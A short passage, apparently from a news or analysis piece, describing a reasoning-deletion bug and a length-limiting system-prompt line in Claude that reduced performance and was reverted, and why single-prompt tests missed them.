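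Two of the changes are relevant to short-instruction tests. One was a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Single prompts can't expose this fault because it depends on what happened earlier in the conversation. The same is true of a change in scale factor at a switch point.

The other was a new line in the system prompt that told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The line passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a drop in performance only when it removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It reverted the line four days after release and promised broader evaluations, longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for any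 change that might make its models less capable.
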